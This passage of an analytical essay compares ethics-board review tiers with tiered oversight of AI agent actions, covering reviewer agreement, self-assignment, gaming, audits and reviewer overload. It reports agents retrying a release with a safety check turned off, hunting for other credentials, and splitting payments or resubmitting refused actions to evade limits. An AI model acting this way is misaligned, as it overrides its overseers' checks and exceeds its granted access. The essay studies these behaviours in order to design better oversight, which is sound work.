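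A chart also leaves some questions to judgement, such as "Is the risk minimal?" Two people who answer that question differently can both follow the chart correctly and reach different tiers.

#### What ten in 60 means

Boards departed from the rules most often in the exempt tier. Ten of the 60 exempt studies, or 16.7 percent, should have had board review, six of them expedited and four full-board. With a sample of 60, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 28 percent. Hall and colleagues point out that running a study that needs board review without the board's prior approval is serious noncompliance. The other five mismatches presumably involved projects that needed less review, for example because they didn't count as research on people at all.

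A study can need review without being risky. Expedited review is meant for research of no more than minimal risk, so the six studies that belonged there may have been harmless but failed a condition for exemption, such as how they recorded people's answers. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one in six risky studies escapes review.

The figure is also a share of exempt studies, not of all the studies that needed full-board review, and the two shares can differ widely. VCU, the university whose figures appeared earlier, had about 800 exempt studies and 200 full-board ones. If four in every 60 exempt studies needed the full board, that would be about 53 studies. Together with the 200 that did go to the full board, about 253 studies would have needed it, and roughly one in five of them would have been wrongly placed in the exempt tier. This ignores any that were misplaced in the expedited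 tier. Because the estimate is based on four studies, the true share could be anything from about one in 10 to two in five.

Because so many cases go to the lightest tier, an error rate of under 7 percent there could mean that a fifth of the most serious cases miss the review they need. This is the main reason to audit that tier. The effect is stronger for AI agents, which may take thousands of routine actions for each serious one.

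### Measuring agreement on agent actions

With AI agents, designers can measure agreement over many cases instead of one. But the raw percentage of agreement is misleading when most cases are routine. Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 100 agent actions and each send 10 of them to a person for approval. If they agree on 90 of the 100, then they both let 85 through, both escalate five, and each escalate five more that the other lets through. They agree on only five of the 15 actions that either reviewer escalates.

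Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two reviewers, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers had picked their 10 actions at random, they would have agreed 82 percent of the time, because the probability that both would let an action through is 0.9 × 0.9 and the probability that both would escalate it is 0.1 × 0.1. Their kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more reviewers. It uses the average share of reviewer pairs that agree on each case, and calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each label. Neither kappa is meaningful for a single case, so none can be given for Green's study.

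Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently three simulated reviewers classified 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliance-minded person, and they labeled each action as safe to run, needing approval, or blocked. Their kappa was 0.52, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. If the reviewers used the three labels about equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 68 percent of actions on average.

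The pragmatic reviewer disagreed most with the others. The kappa between the cautious and compliance-minded reviewers was 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer's was only 0.42 with the cautious one and 0.47 with the compliance-minded one. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so they disagreed on at least 42 actions, about a third of the set. This looks more like a difference in how much risk each would accept than random carelessness. If so, an agreed cut-off might bring them closer, but more careful reading wouldn't.

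This is only weak evidence about human reviewers. Turan gave the three models different attitudes to risk, which built in some of the disagreement. Human colleagues with the same training might agree more, or they might agree less because people get distracted and misread commands. Turan also deliberately chose hard actions, including 54 ambiguous cases, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones. An agent's ordinary workload would contain many more easy cases.

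Still, the result fits the hypothesis that AI schemes will have the same trouble with consistency as ethics boards. Turan's own labels matched the majority of the three reviewers on only 74 percent of actions, and the rest of the paper, including a simulation of reviewer fatigue, used those labels as the answer key. A company that scores its automated checker against one engineer's labels could therefore be partly measuring how closely the checker matches that engineer's tolerance for risk.

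### When disagreement is error

Some disagreements over tiers plainly come from mistakes. When a board exempts a study that doesn't qualify, it has broken the rule. A chair who thinks a 1-in-100,000 risk of death far exceeds any risk in a child's daily life may not know the figures for car trips.

The car example can also involve a disagreement about values. A chair could accept the figures and still hold that a risk a researcher imposes for other people's benefit is worse than the same risk on a family outing. That is a respectable moral view, but the definition of minimal risk compares only the probability and size of the harm, so a chair who applies this view is replacing the rule rather than interpreting it.

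Sometimes nobody can tell whether a review board made an error until someone with authority rules on it. A well-known project in Michigan aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, and the board at Johns Hopkins treated it as exempt. After the results came out, according to Patel and colleagues, the federal oversight office said the project had needed full board approval and patients' consent. The two bodies disagreed about how the rules applied to a project that was both research and an effort to improve care, and the office prevailed because it supervises the boards.

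There is a serious argument for allowing some variation between boards. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* notes that the US rules deliberately let each board decide how much risk is acceptable, out of a commitment to local control. Boards serve different populations, and a procedure that is routine for one hospital's patients may frighten another's. Robertson considers whether each university might reflect its community's values, but asks whether research subjects in Idaho are more susceptible to risk than those in Arizona. He also points out that outsiders can learn from local experiments only if they can see what each board does and whether it works.

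In Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, Marjorie Speers, who worked on the accreditation of research-protection programmes, sensibly distinguished necessary from unnecessary variation between review boards. Some variation is necessary because institutions and their patients differ, but some arises only because boards are unfamiliar with the regulations. She considered variation in decisions about exemption and expedited review mostly unnecessary, since those decisions depend on how a board reads the regulations and what it is comfortable doing.

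The case for letting the tiers of AI agents' actions vary is strong between organisations and weak within one. A hospital and a games studio can reasonably put the same database command in different tiers, because a 30-hour outage would do far more harm at the hospital. But if two engineers at the hospital would put the same command in different tiers, its tier depends on who is on duty rather than on a deliberate choice. Even if the engineers disagree because their values differ, that is a reason for the hospital to set one tier for both.

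An operator could find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking assigners to record, separately from the tier, what the action would destroy, whether anyone could restore it, and who authorised it. If two assigners disagree about whether a backup exists, someone can check. If they agree on all the facts and still choose different tiers, they have different cut-offs, and a manager has to pick one. The operator could also give some assigners the same case again a few weeks later. Anyone who chooses a different tier the second time, with no new information, is being inconsistent rather than expressing a value.

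### Making assignment more consistent

#### Decision charts

The best evidence for detailed criteria comes from committees that review research on animals. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, sent each of 150 proposals to a second committee after one committee had judged it. The two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* reports that the second committees' tendency to be harsher explains part of the result but not all of it. The committees also rated several aspects of each proposal. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that they disagreed significantly on every aspect except the animals' expected pain, the only one for which they had detailed classification criteria.

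That is encouraging, but it is one criterion in one study, and pain may be easier to rate than the quality of a research design. Boards departed from the official charts most often on the exempt tier, despite its written conditions, which suggests that criteria alone are not enough. Even detailed criteria need to be applied by someone who knows them and has no stake in the answer.

A chart is probably most useful when it replaces a question of judgement with one of fact. Reviewers may disagree about whether a deletion is serious, but an engineer or a program can check whether a person can restore the data from a copy that the agent cannot reach. Some judgement will remain, because someone has to decide which facts matter, but that person decides once, and openly.

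#### Published precedents

A precedent is a past case published with its tier and the reasons for it. MRI research on children shows how one can help. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* reported that boards had rated such studies anywhere from minimal to high risk, then assessed the risks of each part of the procedure. It concluded that the scan itself doesn't exceed minimal risk, but that the sedation and contrast enhancement researchers sometimes add do exceed it. A board that accepts this reasoning can check whether a study uses sedation or contrast enhancement instead of relying on a general impression of MRI.

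Precedents suit cases that a chart didn't anticipate, and they should matter more for agents than for ethics boards because agents repeat similar actions so often. But if the first assigner wrongly treats an action as harmless, everyone who looks up that decision will repeat the mistake. Robertson suggests a default that boards could depart from only by deliberate decision, though he has local policies in mind rather than single cases. If precedents worked the same way, an assigner could choose another tier by recording a reason, and repeated departures would suggest that the precedent is wrong.

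#### One central assigner

US regulators eventually dealt with the multi-hospital problem more directly. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has generally required a single board to review a federally funded study at several US institutions. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* explains that the requirement was introduced because separate reviews were slow, repeated the same work, and could contradict each other. Voluntary sharing had been unpopular. When Patel's coordinating team strongly encouraged all 14 hospitals to rely on its university's board, only one did.

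A single board gives each study one answer, but two similar studies may still get different answers because different lead boards may review them. If the single board makes a mistake, the mistake applies at every site. Green's study would have had one outcome instead of four, but the reviewing board could have been the one that exempted it or the one that rejected it.

The EU's AI Act works more like the older American system. Providers classify their own products, so two firms with nearly identical hiring tools could classify them differently.

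A company can easily centralize assignment by having one program assign every action to a tier. A program with fixed rules will put identical actions in the same tier, which no group of people can guarantee. It is harder to treat actions alike when they have the same effect but look different. For example, an agent may delete a folder with a direct command or by running a script, and a program that matches command names could put the two in different tiers. The designer should therefore test pairs of actions that differ only in form and count how often their tiers differ. If a language model assigns the tiers, it is also worth testing identical actions repeatedly. Turan found that a model's overall error score barely changed across three runs, but an overall score can stay steady while the results for individual actions change.

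Central assignment also hides disagreement. When 43 sites answered separately, their disagreement showed that the study was hard to place. A single assigner gives one answer per case, which doesn't show whether the case was easy or hard.

#### Two independent assigners

Having two assigners judge each case separately makes the hard cases visible again. The simplest rule is to use the stricter of the two tiers they choose. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are serious, and that each assigner misses 20 percent of the serious ones and wrongly escalates 10 percent of the harmless ones. A single assigner would miss 10 serious actions and escalate 95 harmless ones. Two assigners whose errors are independent would together miss only two serious actions but escalate about 180 harmless ones.

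When assigners differ in their tolerance for risk, the most cautious one decides the outcome under this rule. In Turan's set, if an action could run only when both the pragmatic and the cautious reviewer called it safe, at most 45 of the 125 actions would run, and the rest would go to a person or be blocked. Turan chose hard cases, so a larger share would run in an ordinary workload, but a company should still agree on a cut-off before it adds a second assigner.

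The gain also depends on the errors being independent. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things, and so are two people working from the same misleading description. A second assigner who can see the first answer may simply agree with it or, like Plous and Herzog's second committees, favor the harsher verdict.

Assigning every case twice is too expensive for most ethics boards, and for companies that use people to assign cases. A random sample would give most of the information. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day could have a second assigner judge 500 of them without seeing the first assigner's answers, and calculate kappa each week. It should also add cases from near the boundaries between tiers and score them separately, because a random sample would be almost all easy cases. If the disagreements cluster around one type of action, such as installing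 software packages, the company can write a rule for that type and check the following week whether the two assigners agree on those actions.

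## Keeping the reviewed party from steering cases to a lighter tier

Even two independent assigners can put a case in the wrong tier if the description they work from is inaccurate, and that description usually comes from the party under review. Researchers fill in the ethics application, a software provider states its system's intended purpose, and a user tells an agent which commands it may run without asking. All of them save time or money if the case is assigned to a lighter tier.

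Cases end up in too light a tier through honest mistakes, convenience or deliberate gaming. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000. A clerk who lets an agent pay $10,500 without approval, thinking the limit excludes sales tax, has made an honest mistake. A clerk who exempts a whole list of suppliers because the approval requests are a nuisance is acting for convenience, and probably expects no harm. A clerk who splits a $12,000 invoice to keep it from the manager is gaming the limit. The evidence is strongest for convenience, fairly good for honest mistakes and weak for deliberate gaming, which people have good reason to hide.

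### Honest mistakes

#### The exempt wizard

The most direct test of self-assignment in research ethics is a pilot by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 US federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal funds. The Partnership built a web form, the "exempt wizard", that leads investigators through the federal decision charts and shows whether their study is exempt. Between 2014 and 2017, ten volunteer universities put 542 cases through the wizard, and each university's board reviewed the same cases independently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average.

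The wizard fully processed only 264 of the 542 cases. It flagged roughly 30 percent for features that might need a closer look, such as research on children or prisoners, or instructors studying their own students. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that investigators were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". Its result matched the board's in 81 percent of the 264 cases, or about 214. So it produced the board's answer without help in about 40 percent of all cases.

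That leaves about 50 disagreements. The Association attributes at least 10 to universities whose own criteria are stricter than the federal ones, and up to 23 to investigators who misunderstood the exempt categories. It suggests that agreement might have reached 94 percent without these cases. Excluding the university cases is fair, because the wizard applied the federal rules. Excluding the misunderstandings is harder to accept, because the pilot was meant to test whether investigators could apply the exempt categories accurately. If only the university cases are excluded, agreement rises to about 85 percent.

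The Association doesn't count how many errors went in each direction, but there are two signs of under-assignment. In the 10 cases with stricter local criteria, the wizard presumably exempted studies the board wanted to review. It also failed to screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that collected potentially identifiable data. Those surveys are among the ones that most need a second look. The wizard may also have made the opposite error, flagging some studies that a board would have considered plainly exempt.

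The designers responded by revising the wizard to ask the disqualifying questions first. In a demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was ineligible. The revised wizard also covers fewer exempt categories and refers studies to the board if they combine identifiers with topics such as mental illness, immigration status or personal finances.

The pilot provides little evidence about gaming, because a board was going to review every case anyway and an investigator gained nothing by giving a misleading answer. A follow-up had the same limitation. Investigators copy a response code from the wizard into their ordinary application, and the researchers compare the wizard's "unofficial determination" with the decision of the board's staff, according to the instructions on Temple University's *IRB Wizard* page. Accuracy could well be lower once the wizard's answer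 determines the level of review. The Department of Veterans Affairs goes further than the HHS advice and bars investigators from deciding on their own whether a study is exempt. However, boards are an imperfect standard for judging the wizard, since 10 of the 60 exempt studies in Hall's sample belonged in a heavier tier.

#### Research relabelled as quality improvement

A project can also leave the review system if its leader calls it quality improvement, meaning an effort to make an organisation's own services work better. The health sciences board at the University of Wisconsin–Madison once needed a full-time reviewer to sort these projects from research. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) describes how the board turned its guidance into a tool, released in 2013, with questions that project leaders could answer themselves. Formal submissions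 fell by 30 percent in the first year and another 30 percent in the second, about half in total.

The board presumably wanted most of that drop in submissions, but submissions would also have dropped if people had begun to pass research off as quality improvement. Gretchen Anding, the board's assistant director, knew of a few research projects whose leaders had certified them as quality improvement, which she attributed to misread questions. Another university office stopped the projects and sent them back, and her staff looked for the confusing question so they could improve it.

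This is decent evidence of honest error but hardly any evidence of deliberate relabelling. Projects that never needed anything from another office would not have come to light this way, so the true number could be higher. In the dispute over the Michigan catheter project, a board and its federal regulator also disagreed about where the line lies, which makes it hard to accuse a project leader of bad faith. Some universities would have trouble checking. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) tells researchers not to submit the completed form, with one exception, so the board has no full list of the projects that researchers have decided don't need its review.

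### Convenience

The numbers are much larger for AI agents. Claude Code's users can write allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer directly. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

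These figures are strong evidence that people loosen their own checks, because they record actions rather than survey answers. They are weaker evidence that people choose too light a tier, since a user who switches off the prompts on a disposable test machine has arguably chosen the right one, and Anthropic doesn't separate those machines from ones with access to live data. The company also published the figures as part of its argument for replacing prompts with an automated checker. Even so, it is hard to believe that nearly half of all users had a good reason to exempt almost everything. A rule can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone, for example if someone writes it for a hobby project and later uses the same machine for work.

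These users wanted fewer interruptions, which can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, and probably few of them wanted a dangerous command to run. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most prompts, because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, but they apply again when the user switches modes. Its classifier should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, though a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These safeguards protect users from the agent much better than they protect an employer from its users. If the employer bears the loss, an administrator should probably control the settings.

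Agents also take shortcuts. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent whose software release failed a safety check and that tried again with the check turned off. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic classes such behaviour as overeagerness on the user's behalf, and said it did not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. The motive matters less for an agent than for a clerk, because either way the next agent can use the same gap until somebody closes it.

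### Deliberate gaming

There is little direct evidence of deliberate gaming in either field. There is much better evidence that the rules leave room for it.

#### Choosing a lenient board

A researcher who expects trouble from one review board might look for another. US federal rules don't require researchers to use their own university's board, although most universities do. Independent boards, which charge a fee for each review, handled 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Boards that depend on applicants for income could compete by demanding less of them.

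The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants federally funded researchers to have the right to choose any qualified board. Its main complaint is delay. It describes a study of a rare disease that used only stored samples and took 2.5 years to get approval. An independent board that saw an anonymised description said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that it would have made that decision in about seven days for a fee of $1,105.

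The Institute also argues that choice could protect participants better. A university's board may go easy on the university's own prominent researchers. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial whose lead investigator had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on the same company for research funding. An independent board may also have more experience, having reviewed hundreds of trials of a kind that a university board sees once a year.

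The Institute answers the objection about lax boards by saying that every board must follow the same federal rules and that a failed inspection would threaten an independent board's business. It adds that no evidence shows university boards are ethically superior. But its comparison covers review times and fees, which can't show that independent boards are as careful. The Institute also found that independent boards charge the same fee for every tier. If so, a board does less work for the same money when it exempts a study.

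The reply therefore depends heavily on inspections. The proposal calls for spot checks and more random inspections of boards, but it rejects audits as a way to reform university boards because the federal government lacks the capacity to carry them out. These positions are in some tension. The best answer is that a few large independent boards are easier to inspect than thousands of university ones, and the Institute does suggest concentrating on them. That makes the case for choice reasonable, provided the inspections are in place before researchers start choosing.

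An agent has a similar choice if it can resubmit an action after a refusal. If a checker misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, an agent that makes three attempts will get one through 27 percent of the time. Claude Code limits this by stopping the agent and turning to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

#### Self-exemption under the EU's AI Act

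Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk tier even when the use appears in Annex III. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in human decisions, or departures from them.
- It does preparatory work.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can't use the exemption. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives examples from hiring. Software that organises CV information so recruiters can search it is exempt, but software that supports the recruiter's decision can be high-risk. A company whose product does both has an incentive to describe it as a tool for organising CVs.

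The original proposal to amend the Act would have made these systems harder for regulators to track by ending the duty to register them in an EU database. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. Legislators then restored the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The EU's 2026 regulation keeps registration but requires less information. Providers must also document their reasoning before they put a system on the market, and national authorities should be able to request that documentation. The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how often providers will use or misuse the exemption.

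#### Human involvement in name only

Adding a person can change a system's legal description without changing what it does. If a rule covers only fully automated decisions, a lender can have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that the employee decided. The European Commission's draft guidelines mostly prevent this, since human involvement alone doesn't move a system to a lighter tier. It counts only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. The lender's system would presumably fail that test, because the employee only confirms a refusal the system has already produced.

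Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company intended to create an empty role or the employee gradually stopped checking. The result for the applicant is the same, which is a good reason to base a rule on what the employee actually contributes rather than on the company's intentions.

#### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers are the first to judge whether the law covers their hiring tools, and that judgment goes largely unchecked. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using automated tools in hiring must publish an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates. These requirements apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

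In a December 2025 audit, the New York State comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the 32 companies they reviewed, where the city's agency had found one.

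These figures are better evidence of poor detection than of gaming. Some employers may not have known about the law, and others may have sincerely believed that a recruiter's final say put them outside it. But in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed no AI use or posted no audit. Reading the published audits more carefully can't fix this, because an inspector who works from public notices can't distinguish an employer that doesn't disclose its AI from one that has none. The city's oversight of its own AI use has the same weakness, since it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, as City & State New York (2026) noted in its coverage of a later state audit.

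### Remedies that work against a motivated party

Clearer questions reduce honest mistakes, and cutting needless prompts makes people less tempted to switch prompts off, but neither does much to stop someone who is trying to get a lighter check.

#### Judging by effect

If the tier depends on what an action does, the reviewed party can't get a lighter tier by renaming the action. Anthropic has its classifier check where an agent is about to send code, because a command that is routine when it sends code to the team's private storage would cause a leak if the destination were public. But whoever assigns the tier has to know the effect in advance, and a command to delete a folder doesn't show whether the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. When the effect is hard to determine, it is safer to treat it as serious.

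#### Adding up split cases

An agent can evade any limit that applies to one case at a time by splitting a large case into smaller ones. If payments above $500 need approval, it can pay $9,800 in 20 payments of $490 without asking. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to a running total, such as everything the agent pays one supplier within 30 days. The second payment would then need approval because it would bring the total to $980.

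A running total creates false alarms, because a bakery may well buy $490 of flour twice a month. A determined party could also spread the payments over several suppliers. A daily cap on everything the agent pays without approval doesn't detect this kind of splitting, but it limits the possible loss. With a cap of $2,000, four payments of $490 would go through and the fifth would wait for approval, no matter who received them.

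Similarly, the European Commission's draft counts linked systems as one, even if some components would be exempt on their own. It excludes only components that are genuinely separable.

Delegation between agents is a less obvious form of splitting. When one agent hands a task to another, the second receives the instruction as if a user had given it, so a step the first agent chose for itself looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still detect that the step was the first agent's idea, and again when the results come back.

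#### Withholding the applicant's argument

Whoever assigns a case to a tier needs the facts of the case but not the applicant's argument for a lighter tier. Anthropic uses a classifier to block dangerous actions by an AI agent, and it removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of real overeager actions. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but without the user's messages it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

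Withholding material can deprive the classifier of evidence it needs. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

Ethics boards have to rely on the applicant's account, because the applicant writes the protocol they review, but they can leave less room for persuasion. The exemption form at Iowa State University has only closed questions, with no space for a narrative, though an applicant can still give a false answer. When the reviewed party is an AI agent, a program can often check the answer directly, for example by looking up who owns a job.

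#### Auditing at random

Some false answers will get past all of these measures. Random audits can deter them if the audits are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough. Let *G* be what a party gains by under-assigning a case and *P* the penalty if someone catches it. Let *q* be the share of cases that auditors check and *d* the chance that an audit detects the false assignment. The chance of being caught is then *q* × *d*, and the average penalty per false assignment is *q* × *d* × *P*. Cheating stops paying when

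*q* × *d* × *P* > *G*, or equivalently *q* > *G* / (*d* × *P*).

If the gain from steering a case is $200, the penalty is $5,000 and an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting the steering, auditors need to check at least 200 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 5 percent, of cases. The table shows how much this share changes with the assumptions.

| Gain | Penalty | Chance that an audit detects it | Audit rate needed |
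|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5,000 | 80% | 5% |
| $200 | $1,000 | 80% | 25% |
| $200 | $5,000 | 6% | 67% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 80% | No rate is enough |

The 6 percent in the third row roughly matches the New York agency's rate, if all 17 of the state's findings were real violations. At that level, improving the auditors would help more than adding audits. In the last row, the formula gives an impossible 250 percent. Even if auditors checked every case, the average penalty would be only $4,000, so a gain of $10,000 would still be worth the risk. When so much is at stake, someone other than the applicant should assign the tier in advance.

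The formula assumes that the party knows the odds, cares only about money and keeps the gain even when caught. If the party has to return the gain, the required audit rate falls only slightly, from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

Rechecking all of a party's recent cases after one bad finding deters repeat offenders much more than occasional ones. Suppose auditors check only 1 percent of cases but recheck a party's recent cases whenever they find a violation. A party that has under-assigned 20 cases gains $4,000 and has about a 15 percent chance of being caught. If caught, it would face about 16 penalties totaling $81,000, so the expected cost of cheating is about $12,000. A party that under-assigns only two cases gains $400 at an expected cost of about $140, so occasional cheating would still be profitable.

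Auditors also need a complete list to sample from. In the EU, registration lists the systems whose providers claimed the exemption, but not those whose providers ignored the law. An auditor in New York who sampled only from published bias audits would miss employers that published none, and would need another source, such as software purchase records. Agents' actions are easier to list because an operator can log all of them automatically, including those that no rule required anyone to check.

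Penalties should depend on whether the party knew the information it gave was wrong. If an honest mistake on a form cost a researcher $5,000, careful researchers would choose full board review whenever they were in doubt, and the board would spend its time on harmless surveys.

#### Who bears the penalty

A fine doesn't deter an agent directly, because the agent has no money to lose and may start a new session without any memory of the last penalty. Its developer could train it to respect the limits, but would need a reason to do so.

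The penalty should therefore fall on the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work. The deployer gains from the faster work, and it controls the agent's instructions, access and spending limits, so it can change them in response to a penalty. Within a company, the penalty should fall on the team that set up the agent, for the same reasons. If the IT department bears the penalty for an outage caused by another team's broad allow-rule, the other team has no reason to give up the rule.

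The alternative is to restrict the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent caught splitting payments must get approval for every payment for 30 days. If it makes 50 payments a day and each review costs $20, the restriction costs the deployer $30,000, six times the $5,000 fine. A reviewer also checks every payment during that period, which helps whether the agent was evading the limit or had misunderstood it.

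## Keeping the number of reviews within what reviewers can do well

Suppose an agent that split payments must now get approval for all 50 payments it makes each day. The restriction protects the company only while the approver still reads each one. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can examine them properly, reviewers either delay cases or rush them, and ethics boards have done both.

### How ethics boards spent their time

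Two federal reports on US ethics boards appeared in June 1998 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) surveyed more than 2,000 board members, officials and researchers for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. It concluded that the boards gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, warned that the boards' effectiveness was at risk because they reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

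Bell and colleagues estimated that 491 boards did 284,000 reviews in a year. About 105,000 of these were first reviews of new studies, and the rest were annual reviews and amendments. The busiest tenth of boards had 34 times as many first reviews as the quietest tenth, but only about six times as many hours of full-board meetings. A new study that went to the full board got about three minutes of meeting time at the busiest boards and 21 at the quietest. The quietest boards spent more than three minutes even on the average expedited study.

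Meeting time understates the work, because members also read the papers beforehand. Counting everyone's hours, the busiest boards spent 7.1 hours on a first review and the quietest spent 14.9, a gap of about two to one rather than seven to one. But administrative staff supplied about half of the hours at the busiest boards, compared with 7 percent at the quietest. The members themselves spent about 1.8 hours per study at the busiest boards and seven at the quietest. Some of that difference is probably efficiency, since administrative staff can spot a missing form as well as members can, but the people who have to judge the risk still spend much less time on each study at the busiest boards.

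Staff from the HHS Office of Inspector General looked mainly at busy review boards. They visited six heavily funded academic health centres, where first reviews had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years. A typical recent meeting there lasted about two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, nine expedited ones, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants. That is an average of about 100 seconds for each of the 91 items. In a later memo on low-volume boards, the office found no significant rise in the number of studies, though it thought limited resources might hold those boards back too.

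The two reports also relied on different evidence. Bell and colleagues asked people how well the system worked. Nearly all board chairs agreed their board protected participants, and only 4 percent of members thought a heavy workload might be compromising their reviews. The Inspector General's staff heard similar confidence, but when they asked what it was based on, officials almost always cited a lack of serious problems or complaints. That is weak evidence of good reviewing, because a board that overlooked a risk might never hear about it.

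Neither report measured how often boards approved a study they should have stopped. Bell and colleagues collected some figures on harm. Among boards that reported any, high-volume boards had 9.3 studies with harm per 100 first reviews, and low-volume boards had 14. These figures give no sign that haste hurt participants, but hurried boards may also learn of fewer harms, and the two groups reviewed somewhat different kinds of research. The Inspector General also did not claim that harm was widespread. The boards' record is good evidence that they were overloaded, but it provides little information about how many errors overload causes.

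#### Reviews that changed nothing

Much of the boards' workload came from routine paperwork on studies they had already approved. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), in its volume on such studies, describes a board that approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. At another board, an official counted 53 reports of harm over two meetings, none of which had led to any change. The reports came from large trials run at many sites, and they seldom gave the number of patients enrolled. A board that read about one heart attack couldn't tell whether it was one among 50 patients or 5,000.

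Even after a run of 53 reports without a change, up to about 6 percent of such reports could still matter, by the 3/*n* rule. But members were unlikely to find those few by reading the reports one at a time, without the totals. The Inspector General recommended that expert monitoring boards send ethics boards compiled assessments instead, and that the government drop or relax the requirement for a full annual review of every study. Nearly two years later, according to CancerNetwork, the office said that few of its reforms had been enacted. This has since changed in part. According to VCU's chart, expedited studies there now get continuing review only if the board calls for it.

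### Whether lighter tiers freed time for serious cases

The lighter tiers are officially meant to free reviewers for riskier studies. They clearly save work. Among high-volume boards, those that made heavy use of the exempt and expedited tiers spent an average of 4.9 hours on a first review, compared with 8.1 hours for those that made little use of them. But these figures don't show whether any of the time saved went to the riskier studies.

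To see why, suppose that a light review takes two hours and a full-board review takes 10. A board with 64 percent of its studies in the lighter tiers would average 4.9 hours per study, and a board with 24 percent there would average 8.1. These averages match the real ones, even though both boards spend the same 10 hours on each full-board study. To find out whether the saved time went to serious studies, researchers would have to compare the hours spent on full-board studies alone, which Bell and colleagues don't report for the two groups.

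Boards also missed many chances to reduce their workload. For each kind of study they could have exempted or expedited, between 25 and 77 percent of boards routinely did a heavier review than the rules required. Fifteen percent of boards expedited nothing and 35 percent exempted nothing. Some may have had good local reasons, but a board that complains of overload while sending exempt studies to its full committee is causing part of that overload.

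Ethics boards sometimes review studies that never enrol anyone. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* describes 144 such studies at Northwestern University, which closed in 2010 and 2011. The full board had reviewed 94 of them, and the 144 studies generated 607 further submissions, about four each. A board can't know in advance which studies will fail to recruit, but it could put off some of the later paperwork until the first participant enrols.

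#### Waiting times

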